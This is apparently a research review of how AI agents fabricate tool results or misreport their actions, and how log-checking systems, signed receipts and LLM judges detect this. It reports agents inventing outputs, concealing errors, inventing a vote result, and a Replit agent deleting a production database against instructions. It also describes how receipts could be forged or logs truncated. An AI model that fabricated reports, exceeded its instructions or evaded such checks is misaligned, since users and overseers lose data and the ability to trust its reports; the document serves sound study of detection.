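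Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found almost no concealment of visible errors. Their benchmark has 1,024 items in 16 invented company systems, such as banking and flight information. The model had to look up an exact value with a tool, and every call returned an unusable result. In two of the eight failure types, the result had the status "error". In the other six, it had the status "ok" even though the value was missing, stale or corrupted.

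The main tests used Gemini-2.5-flash and the 688 items in which the tool was supposed to provide the requested value. A larger Gemini model labelled a response dishonest if it asserted a value that the tool's result did not support, or if it declined to answer and gave a false reason, such as an invented company policy. With a typical deployment prompt, 14.1% of responses were dishonest.

The fabrication rate was 0% when the status was "error". When the status was "ok", it ranged from 3.5% for results cut off before the value to 45.3% for results in which "[REDACTED]" replaced the value. Repeating an unusable value also counted as fabrication, so "The current balance is #Zx!!" had the same label as an invented balance of $4,182.30, although most users would probably notice that the first was wrong.

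The prompt also affected the rate, which was 10.2% with a neutral prompt and 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a widely used agent framework. When Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin each response with a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed, the rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The line gave the model an accepted way to report failure, and software can read it without interpreting the rest of the answer. Tests on three other models confirmed some of the main patterns, but the researchers ran the full set of conditions on only one model, and a person checked only 30 of the labels.

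*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks, using real files, databases and a local web server instead of invented tool replies. The researchers introduced nine kinds of fault into the tasks, for 2,100 faulted runs in total. A judge compared each final answer with the known correct one and labelled it correct, fabricated or an honest failure. The "fabricated" label covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent stated as fact, even if it had copied the value accurately from a faulty result.

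Overall, 17.3% of the runs ended in such an answer, ranging from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the tool returned only part of the data, the rate was 38.3%. In one of these runs, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, although the correct total was $48,750. The rate for data that was really incomplete is probably higher than 38.3%, because the partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. When the operating system denied access to a file, 15.3% of runs ended in such an answer and 78.1% ended in an honest failure.

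A further test varied only the content of the faulty result, keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the result contained partial data, and in 16.0% when it was a message that the data was unavailable. When the result was partial or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs.

Kaynar and colleagues found that cut-off data often misled agents, whereas Sethi and colleagues found that it rarely did. The results probably differ because of what remained after the cut. In the benchmark with company systems, the result ended before the requested value, so the model had nothing to report. With half a sales table, however, a model can still add up the remaining figures and report a wrong total.

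The same distinction may explain why instructions helped in one study but only sometimes in the other. The status line worked when the model could see that a value was missing or unreadable. An instruction never to invent data reduced fabrication from about 15% to 6% when access was denied, but the rate stayed near 40% when the agent received partial data. An agent that mistakes half a table for the whole has no reason to think the instruction applies.

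### What a fault-injection test can prove

Several of these experiments use *fault injection*, in which the researcher introduces a known fault and observes what the agent does. If the fault is false information and the agent repeats it, the test shows that the fault spread to the answer, but not that the agent ignored evidence against it.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong et al., 2026) separates these two conclusions by the order of events. Let T_E be the step at which evidence against the false information has fully entered the agent's context, and T_S the first step at which the agent uses the affected fact. We can say that the agent relied on the false information despite evidence it already had only if T_E < T_S. The evidence must also be sufficient. For example, a list of a product's valid options doesn't contradict a wrong option in an order until the agent knows which product the order is for.

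One of their faults blocks a change to a flight reservation while the tool still returns "success". An agent may tell the user that the flight has changed and only then read the reservation, which shows the old flight. Another may read the reservation first and still say the flight has changed. The log contradicts the claim in both runs, but only the second agent had seen the old flight before making the claim. If an agent never reads the reservation, the log contains only the false "success".

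He et al. ran 1,191 tests with five agent configurations on retail and airline tasks. In 44 runs, the agent adopted false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the false information in 17 of these runs and afterward in 27, so counting all 44 as cases of ignored evidence would be wrong for most of them.

By this standard, the test with the broken file reader shows agents ignoring evidence, because the error message arrived before the final answer. The test with the partial sales table shows this only if something else in the run revealed that rows were missing. A checker can usually tell the two cases apart if the log keeps tool results in order and matches what the model received.

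### Which failures a log exposes

The table combines the three failures with the main rates. The rates come from different tasks and definitions, so they are not directly comparable.

| Failure | What the log contains | Can the log expose it? | Rates in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call was made | no entry for the claimed call | yes, if the log is complete | 0–42.5% of runs, by model (Gurram) |
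| A visible error was ignored | an error before the report | yes, unless another call supplied the result | 0% (Sethi and colleagues), 15.3% after denied access (Kaynar and colleagues), 62.5% with a broken file reader (Guo and colleagues) |
| A silent error was believed | a result that looks normal | only if the answer departs from the result or another record contradicts it | 3.5–45.3% by failure type (Sethi and colleagues), 38.3% after partial data (Kaynar and colleagues) |

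*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault detection in agents' run records, makes a similar distinction. A tool that fails outright leaves an error status in the record, but altered tool output can be detected only by comparison with a fault-free run. Such a run is rarely available in normal use.

This limits log checks, including those in the monitor built by Kaynar and colleagues. The monitor checks whether the main values in an answer appear in any tool output and recomputes simple totals. A stronger model also reviews the run once an error has appeared. The monitor reduced the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% after tools returned partial data. In those cases, a version that used code alone gave no improvement, with a rate of 40.7%. The $32,000 total would pass a code check because it is the correct sum of the rows in the log.

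Some errors that trigger no warning are easier to catch. If the tool returned "[REDACTED]" and the agent reported a balance of $4,182.30, the log shows that the figure did not come from the tool, even though the entry's status is "ok".

The experiments mostly show that agents handle visible errors better than silent ones. Both studies that varied the type of fault within one design found this, as did Kraishan's test of whether agents notice faults. Even in the study by Guo and colleagues, where agents often concealed visible errors, 10 of the 11 models concealed more when the file opened normally but lacked the answer. Rates of concealing visible errors vary widely across the studies, probably because of differences in answer formats, prompts and scoring rules.

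None of the experiments measured all three failures on the same tasks, so they don't establish which is most common. Most introduced a fault into every test run, but frequency in real use depends on how often faults occur. Suppose that visible errors occur in 100 of 1,000 tasks and silent errors in 10. At the rates reported by Kaynar and colleagues, 15.3% for visible errors and 38.3% for silent ones, agents would give about 15 false answers after visible errors and about four after silent ones. If agents instead reported nearly every visible error, as in the tests by Sethi and colleagues, silent errors would account for most of the false answers. Failures in which the agent makes no call don't depend on tool faults, and Gurram's results suggest that a change to the harness could remove many of them.

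## Tests of systems that check reports against logs

When an agent invents a tool result or ignores an error, its report usually doesn't match the log. Researchers have built software, called *checkers*, to find these mismatches. Some checkers look up signed records of tool calls (*receipts*). Others also use a small language model to find the claims in ordinary prose. A third type has a language model read the whole run and give a verdict.

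Any of these systems can fail in three ways. Suppose an agent reports "I emailed the summary to Alice and Bob", and the log shows one successful `send_email` call, to Alice. The checker may *miss a claim* by reading the sentence as a single email to Alice. It may *match a claim to the wrong call* by accepting the entry for Alice as support for the email to Bob. It may also *rely on a wrong record*. If the mail server returned "success" without sending anything, the claim about Alice is false even though it matches the log.

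Better software can reduce missed claims and wrong matches, but a wrong record misleads any checker that uses only the log. A checker can also raise false alarms by misreading a report or failing to recognise the right call.

### Signed receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a harness that creates a receipt each time it runs a tool. In the table, a *hash* is a short string computed from data that, in practice, changes whenever the data change.

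| Field | Content | Covered by the signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | a unique code for the call | yes |
| Tool name | for example, `email_search` | yes |
| Input hash | hash of the arguments | yes |
| Output hash | hash of the tool's full output | yes |
| Result count | for example, 3 | no |
| Facts | values taken from the output, such as the sender "Alice" | no |
| Time | when the call took place | yes |
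| Duration | for example, 150 milliseconds | no |

The harness computes the signature from the covered fields and a secret key. The model has no access to the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen.

Basu writes that changing the count would break the signature, but the paper's signature formula leaves out both the count and the facts. With that formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. Signing every field would fix this. A checker that still had the tool's full output could also detect the change, because the signature covers the hash of that output.

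After the call, the model receives the output and the receipt's identifier. It writes its reply and adds a list that labels each factual claim with its source and the receipt that supports it. The labels come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge.

The check depends on the claim's label. For a claim taken directly from a tool, such as "Alice sent three emails", the checker finds the receipt, verifies the signature, and compares the count and the facts with the claim. For "there are no emails from Bob", it checks that the count is 0. For an inference, such as "Alice seems worried", it checks only that the emails behind the inference exist. It marks claims without evidence as unverifiable, and if the list is missing, it marks the whole reply as unverifiable. Models supplied the list in about 85 to 92% of replies.

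Basu tested the checker on 1,800 scripted scenarios in four languages. The agent's reply was correct in 600 of them. Each of the other 1,200 contained one of six kinds of inserted error, with 200 scenarios per kind.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong value, such as another sender's name | 89.1% |
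| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| Citation of a web page that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The checker also flagged 4% of the correct replies. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, although the six rates average 87%.

The 94.2% detection rate comes from an easy version of the task. To create a fabricated call, Basu inserted an identifier that belonged to no call in the scenario, so the checker only had to look it up. A lookup should catch every such case, and it is unclear why the checker missed 5.8% of them. An agent in ordinary use may write "I checked your inbox and found three emails", with no identifier. The checker then depends on the model to label that sentence accurately.

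A model could also attach a real receipt to a claim about a different action. For claims taken directly from a tool, the checks Basu lists compare the count and the facts but not the tool's name. The claim "I deleted three emails" might therefore pass with a receipt from a search that found three emails.

These scenarios also did not test the signatures, because all the inserted errors were in the replies, not the receipts. Checking the replies against an unsigned log with the same fields would have caught the same errors, so the results are not evidence for signing the log. They do support comparing replies with a log, because methods that did not use receipts did much worse. A classifier based on features of the reply found 65% of the fabricated calls, and asking the model twice and comparing the answers found 38%.

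### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed exactly these fields and that nobody has changed them since. The tool's output could still be false, the receipt may not belong to the claim, and some calls may have no receipt.

The strength of this proof depends on who can get the key. NabaOS uses the same key to create and verify signatures, so anyone able to verify a receipt could also forge one. Maxwell signs receipts with a private key and verifies them with a public key, so an outside auditor can check the log without being able to forge entries.

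Maxwell's software keeps the private key in a separate process and removes it from the settings it passes to tool servers. But if the key is stored in a file, an agent with shell access under the same user account could read it and sign its own receipts. Maxwell therefore requires a separate user account or container wherever untrusted code runs on the same machine.

Each of Maxwell's log entries also contains a hash that depends on the entries before it, so reordering or editing old entries breaks the chain. In tests, the software rejected all 200 altered receipts and correctly classified 40 calls that succeeded, failed, crashed or were invalid. If someone removes the newest entries from any chain of this kind, the rest is still valid, and only a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would reveal the loss.

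These tests check whether the record changed after it was written, so they don't show that it was accurate to begin with. Maxwell notes that if a server falsely returns success, the result is a validly signed receipt for something that did not happen.

Basu makes a similar objection to *zero-knowledge proofs*, a form of cryptography that needs more computation and can prove that a particular model produced a reply. A proof can take minutes per query, and a model that runs exactly as designed can still produce a false statement.

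### From a sentence to a matching receipt

Maxwell's checker finds claims of finished actions in the agent's prose, so the agent does not need to label them. If the agent replies "I saved the summary to `notes.txt`", the program verifies the signatures on the receipts from the current turn and looks for a successful call to a file-writing tool with `notes.txt` among its arguments. A receipt without arguments is not enough when the reply names a file. If no receipt fits, the program returns the position of the unsupported words and a prompt for the agent to try again. A reply with no such claims passes without a search for receipts.

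The program checks only for claims of finished actions that change something, so it misses other false claims. If an agent invents a temperature of 14°C, for example, its reply would probably pass because it doesn't claim to have changed anything.

Maxwell first tested the checker on a fixed set of 250 replies. It caught 118 of the 122 replies that contained an unsupported claim and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 128, for an accuracy of 93.2%.

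In this set, 100 replies came from models chatting without tools. These replies hardly test whether the program can match claims to receipts, because there are no receipts and every claim of a finished outside action is false. The program scored 91% on them whether or not it used receipts. The rest of the set consisted of 50 cases that Maxwell had labelled and 100 paraphrases.

A further 60 replies came from two models that used working tool servers through Maxwell's software. Some calls succeeded, and others failed, crashed or succeeded on the wrong target. The checker caught 25 of the 26 false claims, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 sound replies, and its accuracy fell to 76.7%. The receipts still reduced false alarms, since without them the checker flagged 24 of the 34.

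Six of the 13 false alarms were matching errors caused by unfamiliar tool names. The other seven were misreadings of "attempted X, but failed", which are more troubling because the checker flagged agents for admitting a failure. Maxwell leaves fixing both problems to future work. Doing so would remove every false alarm in this sample, though new replies might well produce others.

### How often a flag is right

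In Maxwell's test with working tools, 43% of the replies were false. The share is probably much lower in normal use, which would make a flag much less likely to be correct.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports are false, or 5%. At the rates from this test, the checker catches 48 of the 50 and also flags 363 of the 950 sound reports:

P(report false | flag) = 48 / (48 + 363) ≈ 12%

About seven of every eight flags are therefore false alarms. A pass is more informative, because only about two of the 589 reports that pass (0.3%) are false.

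The table repeats the calculation for other shares of false reports.

| Share of reports that are false | Flags that are right, rates from the 60 replies | Flags that are right, rates from the 250 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 12% | 33% |
| 20% | 39% | 70% |

These figures are rough because the test included only 34 sound replies. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 55%. If 5% of reports were false, between 8% and 17% of flags would then be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 5%. Basu's checker, at 4%, would just meet that threshold, but that figure comes from scripted replies.

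Maxwell accepts the false alarms because each causes only one retry, whereas a missed fabrication can corrupt later work. That is reasonable if the agent only rewrites its reply. But if the agent responds to a false alarm by repeating the action, it could email Alice a second time after correctly reporting that it had emailed her. And if a person has to review every flag, checking 411 flags to find 48 false reports is a lot of work.

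Maxwell gave the same 60 replies to other checkers. Two were language models that had to allow or block each reply, given the user's request and the list of executed calls with their arguments. The counts below are calculated from the accuracy and error rates in the paper.

| Checker | False claims caught (of 26) | Sound replies flagged (of 34) | Flags that are right if 5% of reports are false |
|---|---|---|---|
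| Maxwell's, with receipts | 25 | 13 | 12% |
| Maxwell's, without receipts | 25 | 24 | 7% |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B as judge | 26 | 12 | 13% |
| Phi-4-14B as judge | 26 | 21 | 8% |
| DeBERTa, a small text-comparison model | 14 | 0 | 100% in this sample |

Mistral-NeMo did about as well as Maxwell's checker, which runs without a graphics processor and was about eight times faster. DeBERTa missed almost half of the false claims but had the same 80% accuracy as Mistral-NeMo, so accuracy alone is a poor guide. DeBERTa raised no false alarms in this test, but that may be luck, because it flagged 20% of the sound replies in the larger set. Both judges are small models, and the test does not measure how well the strongest models of autumn 2026 would do.

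### Judges that read the whole run

A language model that reads the run can consider claims of any kind and doesn't need a list of tool names. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* divides this work among several judges, each with its own prompt. One checks tool calling, including whether the agent interpreted the outputs faithfully. Its prompt includes the example of an agent that states a fact "from the tool" after the tool returned "No results". Another judge, for logical consistency, checks whether earlier steps support each statement.

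The researchers used an automatic optimiser to improve these prompts. The optimised prompt for logical consistency contains detailed instructions for checking evidence:

- Trace specific data, such as prices, dates and measurements, back to a step that retrieved them.
- Treat phrases such as "as we determined earlier" as a warning sign if no earlier step determined anything.
- Distinguish code that calls a tool from code that only prints what the tool should do.
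- After a failed call, look for data that the agent made up without admitting that it had none.

With the optimised prompt, the judge found 88.8% of the logical-consistency errors in runs of a research agent, up from 57.9%, and 83.1% of those in runs of a coding agent, up from 49.8%.

In the main test, six judges with hand-written prompts read 59 runs of the research agent in which people had marked 281 errors. Together, the judges found 267 of the errors, or 95%. A single judge with one general prompt found at most 154, or 55%. The marked errors included poor plans and wasted steps, so the 95% is not a detection rate for false claims.

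The share of a judge's flags that matched a marked error ranged from 37% for plan quality to 88% for tool calling. The true shares are probably higher, because the judges also found real errors that the annotators had missed. But the runs contained nearly five marked errors each on average, so the test gives little evidence of how often the judges would flag a sound run.

The tool-calling judge found 97% of the errors in its category but cited the right entry for only 41%, so anyone confirming a flag will often have to search the log for the call. This would be a serious weakness in a checker of action claims, because the verdict depends on finding the right call.

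### Judging a run with parts hidden

Logs often omit part of what happened. One entry may cover a script with many commands, a subagent's calls may be in another file, or the harness may have shortened the early history. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) tested how such gaps affect models used as judges. Seven models saw the same recorded runs in full and with parts hidden, in about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks. They had to decide whether a step was correct, whether a run was safe or successful, or which of two runs was better. The models did not judge individual claims about actions, so the results apply to agents' reports only by analogy.

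The researchers took the verdicts that judges got right with the full run and counted how many became wrong or missing when they hid part of the run. This happened to 31% of them when one marker replaced a group of calls or stood for work delegated to another agent, and to 20% when a marker replaced the early history. The balance between wrong and missing verdicts depended on the judge's instructions. The table gives the results for grouped calls.

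| Instructions to the judge | Changed to a wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| First decide whether the evidence is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Request the hidden part if necessary | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Assess the evidence, then review that assessment | 9.4% | 39.9% |

Sheshanarayana and Goli count both outcomes as failures but analyse them separately. The difference matters for checking reports because "undetermined" is the right verdict when the deciding entry is hidden, and a judge that gives no verdict has made no false statement. By that standard, asking about the evidence first is an improvement, even though it raises the total share of lost verdicts from about 16% to 35%.

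A second review helped less than the table suggests. Across all three ways of hiding evidence, it corrected 8.7% of the first-stage verdicts that were wrong or missing but overturned 28.5% of those that were right. The judge received no new evidence before the second review.

Hidden entries also made the judges too lenient. On the two benchmarks with a simple positive or negative verdict, hiding entries led the direct judges to approve 41.3% of the bad runs they had correctly rejected when they saw everything. They rejected only 6.6% of the good runs they had previously approved. If judges of action claims behave the same way, gaps in a log will lead them to accept false claims more often than to reject true ones.

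Letting the judge request the hidden part did not solve the problem, because judges often did not ask. With grouped calls, they asked in 43% of cases. When the researchers restored the hidden entries, the judges recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts but lost 5.2% of those they had kept.

A smaller experiment tested how much detail the restored entries need. The table shows the share of lost verdicts that two models recovered on a benchmark of individual steps.

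| What the judge received | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| The same incomplete run again | 22.5% | 24.6% |
| The names and order of the hidden actions | 42.8% | 34.0% |
| The full hidden entries | 80.0% | 82.5% |

In the first row, the judges recovered almost a quarter of the verdicts without any new evidence, so some of the losses came from the judges' instability. The gap between the other two rows shows that a harness that logs only tool names, perhaps to save space or protect private data, leaves out most of what a judge needs.

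### Wrong records in the tests

These tests provide little evidence of how often a checker trusts a wrong record, because Maxwell labelled the 60 replies by what the servers had returned. If a server had falsely returned success, the label would have been "sound", and a checker that passed the reply would have been marked correct. The prompt for the tool-calling judge also excludes the reliability of outside services from what the judge should assess.

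Basu reports that 1.3% of claims at the highest of the system's five trust levels were wrong, mostly because the tool's output was wrong. The benchmark simulated these outputs, so the figure reflects their error rate rather than that of real tools.

A proper test would label claims by checking the system's actual state instead of the log. For example, researchers could make one in ten calls return "success" without acting, and then label each claim by looking in the mailbox or the database. A checker that relied on the log would accept every false claim of this kind, however well it found claims and matched them to log entries, unless a later entry showed that nothing had changed.

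## Cases from agents in use

Several users and developers have published accounts of agents that gave false reports. These accounts rarely include a complete tool-call log, but most describe the calls well enough to infer what a log would have shown. Most cases here come from ordinary use or a long-running public experiment, and a few from safety tests.

### Actions reported without a call

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. In 71 transcripts, the model claimed to have run code on its own laptop. It had no laptop and no tool for running code, so a checker with a list of the model's tools can reject the claim without searching the log. The model is now old, but the case is still an unusually clear example of fabricated tool use.

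The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals, each with its own computer and internet access. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes a dispute over whether o3 should keep leading the organisation of an event. Human viewers suggested a public vote and then asked for the result. o3 made up a result in its own favour without checking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 looked at the numbers and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3.

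The log entries for o3 alone would show that it had not read the votes, and would contradict "I counted the votes" if they covered every way o3 could have seen them. But they would not show whether the reported result was wrong, because the uncounted votes could have gone either way. The entry that contradicts the result comes from another agent.

While running an online store, Claude Sonnet 3.7 also falsely reported that it had promoted the store by email and set up landing pages on Instagram and Google, until a fan wrote to point out that none of this had happened. An agent with its own computer can send email from a browser, so a checker would have to search the log's browser entries too before contradicting the claim.

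*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) lists more recent bug reports about Claude Code, in which the model described tool output that no tool had produced. According to the title of one report, this happens when the harness cancels part of a batch of parallel calls, or when the batch appears empty. The site has no connection with Anthropic, and the reports it lists are user complaints that engineers may not have confirmed.

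If the title is accurate, the log would contain a request for each call in the batch but no result for some, which would contradict a claim about what those calls returned. As with a timeout, the actions may still have taken place, so a log needs to record whether a cancelled call had started.

### An error that the agent did not mention

In *Your Agent Lied About Running the Code*, Wu Long describes a case from issue 60497 in OpenClaw's bug tracker. A user asked an OpenClaw agent for a Python script that reads a data file and prints basic statistics. The shell returned `python: command not found`, but the agent reported column names and row counts. It also told the user that the script was ready and saved in the workspace, though no such file existed.

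The report makes two claims about the agent's actions. The first is that the statistics came from running the script. The log contradicts this unless a later call succeeded, and Wu Long mentions none. The second is that the agent saved the script, which requires a file-writing call in the log. If the log covers every way to write a file and shows no such call, it contradicts this claim too. If it does show one, only checking the workspace reveals that the file is missing.

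Wu Long blames the model, because the harness had passed the error on correctly. But OpenClaw also mislabelled such errors. Its shell tool used to return the status "completed" even when the shell could not find the command (exit status 127), and the error appeared only in the output text. The code change *fix(exec): treat shell exit codes 126/127 as failures instead of completed* describes scheduled jobs that failed with the same Python message day after day while OpenClaw recorded them as "ok". After the change, the tool returns "failed" for these errors.

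Wu Long does not give the status the agent received in issue 60497. If it was "completed", a checker that read only the status field would have accepted the agent's report, while one that read the output would have rejected it. The old label may also have made the model's mistake more likely, since the model Sethi and colleagues tested fabricated values only when the status was "ok".

### A missing attachment, an unconfirmed flight and the wrong link

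The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested three agents on 12 office and personal tasks, such as onboarding an employee or booking a flight. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which mainly examined whether agents expose sensitive data during routine work. A language model played the user. Most tools ran on local servers that imitated the real services, but the Slack tool posted to a real workspace. The harness recorded each action as a separate step.

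The researchers reviewed the runs and found what they call "claim-action mismatches". In one case, an agent said that an email had an attachment, but the call that sent the email included none. The log contradicts this claim whether or not the mail server's "success" was accurate, because the attachment would have been one of the call's arguments.

A checker that searches all the arguments for the file name could still wrongly confirm that the file was attached. If the body of the email reads "I attach `handover.pdf`", the search will find a match there even if nothing was attached. The checker has to look in the field for attachments.

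The institutes' own scoring also used the arguments. To decide whether an agent had put a password in an email, the language model acting as judge checked the contents of the email call, not the agent's final answer. If the agent never sent the email, the criterion counted as "not applicable" rather than as a pass. The same distinction is useful when checking agents' reports. "I sent no confidential data to the client" is true if the agent sent nothing, but most users would take it to mean that the agent sent an email containing no confidential data.

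In another case, an agent confirmed a flight booking without evidence that the booking existed. The agent used a browser, so the log consists of page loads, clicks and typed text. A successful click on "Pay" shows only that the agent pressed the button. Confirming the claim requires a later page with a confirmation or a booking number. Without such a page, the log contradicts the claim if it shows that the agent stopped before payment. Otherwise, the claim is undetermined.

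A browser agent can also misread evidence it really saw. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an agent that had to log in to a website. It saw a "Logout" link and correctly inferred that the login had worked. It then clicked the link, which logged it out, and the "Login" link reappeared. In its final report, the agent wrote that the "Login" link was present, "indicating a successful login".

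No call in this run failed, and the link that the agent cited was on the page, so a checker that only compared the quoted evidence with the last page would accept the report. The log supports the claim that the agent logged in earlier, but contradicts the claim that it was still logged in when the run ended. To catch this error, a checker has to detect the click on "Logout" in between and account for the fact that a "Login" link normally means the user is logged out.

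### Files moved to a folder that did not exist

In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, on a Windows computer. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there into a new folder, `anuraag_xyz project`. The agent replied that it could not rename the folder it was in and suggested creating the new folder first. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, sets out what followed:

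1. The agent ran `mkdir` to create the folder. The command failed, but the agent took it to have succeeded.
2. It ran `move` commands to put the files in the new folder.
3. It listed the old folder, saw no files there and declared this stage of the work complete.

When Gupta could not find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo the move. The agent could not find the files either.

According to Gupta's analysis, the later commands destroyed the files because of how Windows treats a missing destination. If the destination folder doesn't exist, `move` renames the file to the last part of the path instead of putting it inside a folder. If the old folder held `a.txt`, `b.txt` and `c.txt`, Windows would rename `a.txt` to `anuraag_xyz project`, then overwrite it with `b.txt` and then with `c.txt`, leaving only the contents of `c.txt`. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses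 “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* repeat this explanation.

Gupta's analysis may be wrong. He wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command and had analysed it with the help of AI. On the forum Hacker News, several programmers disagreed with him. One wrote that `move *` with a single file name as its target stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". They added that `move` normally asks before it overwrites a file, except when it is run from a batch script, as the agent's commands may have been. Another pointed out that the last file should still have existed under the new name, but it did not appear in the output Gupta published. The commenters did not settle where the files went.

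The verdict on the agent's claim doesn't depend on that question. An empty source folder has at least three possible explanations: the files reached the new folder, they overwrote one another, or something else deleted or misplaced them. The listing therefore supports the claim that the files left the old folder, but doesn't establish whether they are in the new one. An error message or a non-zero exit status from `mkdir` would contradict the claim that this command had created the folder. It is unclear whether the log had either, since the agent later said that the command had "likely failed silently".

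Gupta criticised the agent for not checking that `mkdir` had worked. The agent did check the state after the move, but in the wrong folder. It also told Gupta that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder, even though its `move` command pointed outside that folder. If a harness lets an agent write to places it cannot read, neither the agent nor the log has evidence of the write's effect.

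A user of Antigravity, Google's coding environment, reported a more extreme version in May 2026. According to *Antigravity bug* (2026), when the user pressed "Accept all" to approve the agent's proposed changes, the program would finish without writing anything to disk. The agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash, then reported success and supplied test results, confirmations that the files existed and samples from an audit log.

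The log's contents here would depend on when the program writes its entries. If the program records an edit as soon as the user accepts it, the log would wrongly support the claim that the agent had changed the files. The claim that the tests passed is easier to refute. If, as the user says, no tests ran, neither a complete log nor the operating system's process records would have an entry for them.

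### Wrong reports of failure

Agents can also report a failure that did not occur. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Coding Tool Bug* describes a complaint that OpenClaw's edit tool sometimes returns "failed" after it has changed the file as intended. The edit entry in the log would then match an agent's false report that the edit failed and contradict a true report that it succeeded, perhaps made after the agent opened the file and saw the change. The agent could also retry the edit and insert the same text twice, which reading the file first would prevent.

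In another incident in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, after its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it not to touch anything. As Vanlightly recounts, the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data was permanently lost. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

A log would confirm the deletion. It would support "I can't restore the data" only if it recorded a failed attempt to restore it or a reply from the database that no backup existed, and neither account of the incident mentions either. Until Lemkin tried to restore the data, the claim was undetermined. A checker like Maxwell's, which looks only for claims of finished actions, would not examine this claim, although Lemkin could have lost his database by believing it.

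An agent's confession also needs to be checked against the log, however candid it sounds. After Gupta asked for his files, the agent wrote that it had lost his data and accused itself of "gross incompetence", but the log showed only that it could not find the files. The Antigravity agent explained that it had been in a "simulated success loop" and had treated a shadow copy of the file system as the real one. Such explanations are new text from the same model, which may have no better evidence for them than it had for its original report.

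### How a rejection became an endorsement

The AI Village also shows how a false claim can spread when agents read each other's messages. Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool that helps people find out which benefits they qualify for, and four Claude agents promoted it by email. One charity, Heifer International, replied, sending separate rejections to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but also "validated" the tool. The agents built on this claim over tens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, but o3 had run that test. Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally.

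The two replies in the log contradict the claimed endorsement, but a checker has to trace the claim back to those replies. If it accepted any earlier text as a source, it would find plenty of support in the agents' chat and saved notes. The notes that Opus 4.1 received with every prompt contained both its own record of the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's version. A log entry showing that an agent read such notes can support the claim "my notes mention an endorsement", but not the claim that the endorsement happened.

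Saved notes can mislead a single agent as well. When o3 could not create a Twitter account, it proposed an invented name and password as placeholders. Tekofsky suspects that the label "invented" disappears as o3's notes get compressed, so the placeholder later looks like a fact. A checker with the full log could find the step where the value first appeared and see that no tool had returned it.

During the promotion, the four agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, some about the benefits tool and others about a puzzle game. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached a person. A claim to have "contacted 300 organisations and journalists" would roughly match the number of attempts but greatly overstate how many recipients the emails reached. Notices of failed delivery arrive later, so the log entries made at the time of sending may not show which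 emails failed.

### The verdicts

The table lists what a log would probably have held in each case, reconstructed from the published accounts.

| Case | Claim | Relevant log entries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce's tests of o3 | it ran code on its laptop | none, and no tool for running code | contradicted |
| Village vote | the result favoured o3 | no reading of the votes by o3; a later reading by Sonnet 3.7 | contradicted, but undetermined from o3's entries alone |
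| Claude Code batch | a call returned certain output | a request without a result | contradicted |
| OpenClaw script | the statistics came from the script | `python: command not found` | contradicted |
| Email attachment | the email had an attachment | an email call without one | contradicted |
| Flight booking | the flight is booked | no confirmation | undetermined |
| Website login | the login succeeded | a click on "Logout", then a "Login" link | contradicted for the end of the run |
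| Gemini CLI | the files are in the new folder | `mkdir`, `move`, an empty source folder | undetermined, unless an entry shows an error |
| Antigravity files | the agent changed the files | possibly accepted edits | supported, wrongly, if the log counts accepted edits |
| Antigravity tests | the tests passed | no test run | contradicted |
| OpenClaw edit tool | the agent edited the file | "failed" | contradicted, wrongly |
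| Replit database | a rollback is impossible | a deletion, no known rollback attempt | undetermined |
| Heifer International | the charity endorsed the tool | two rejections | contradicted |

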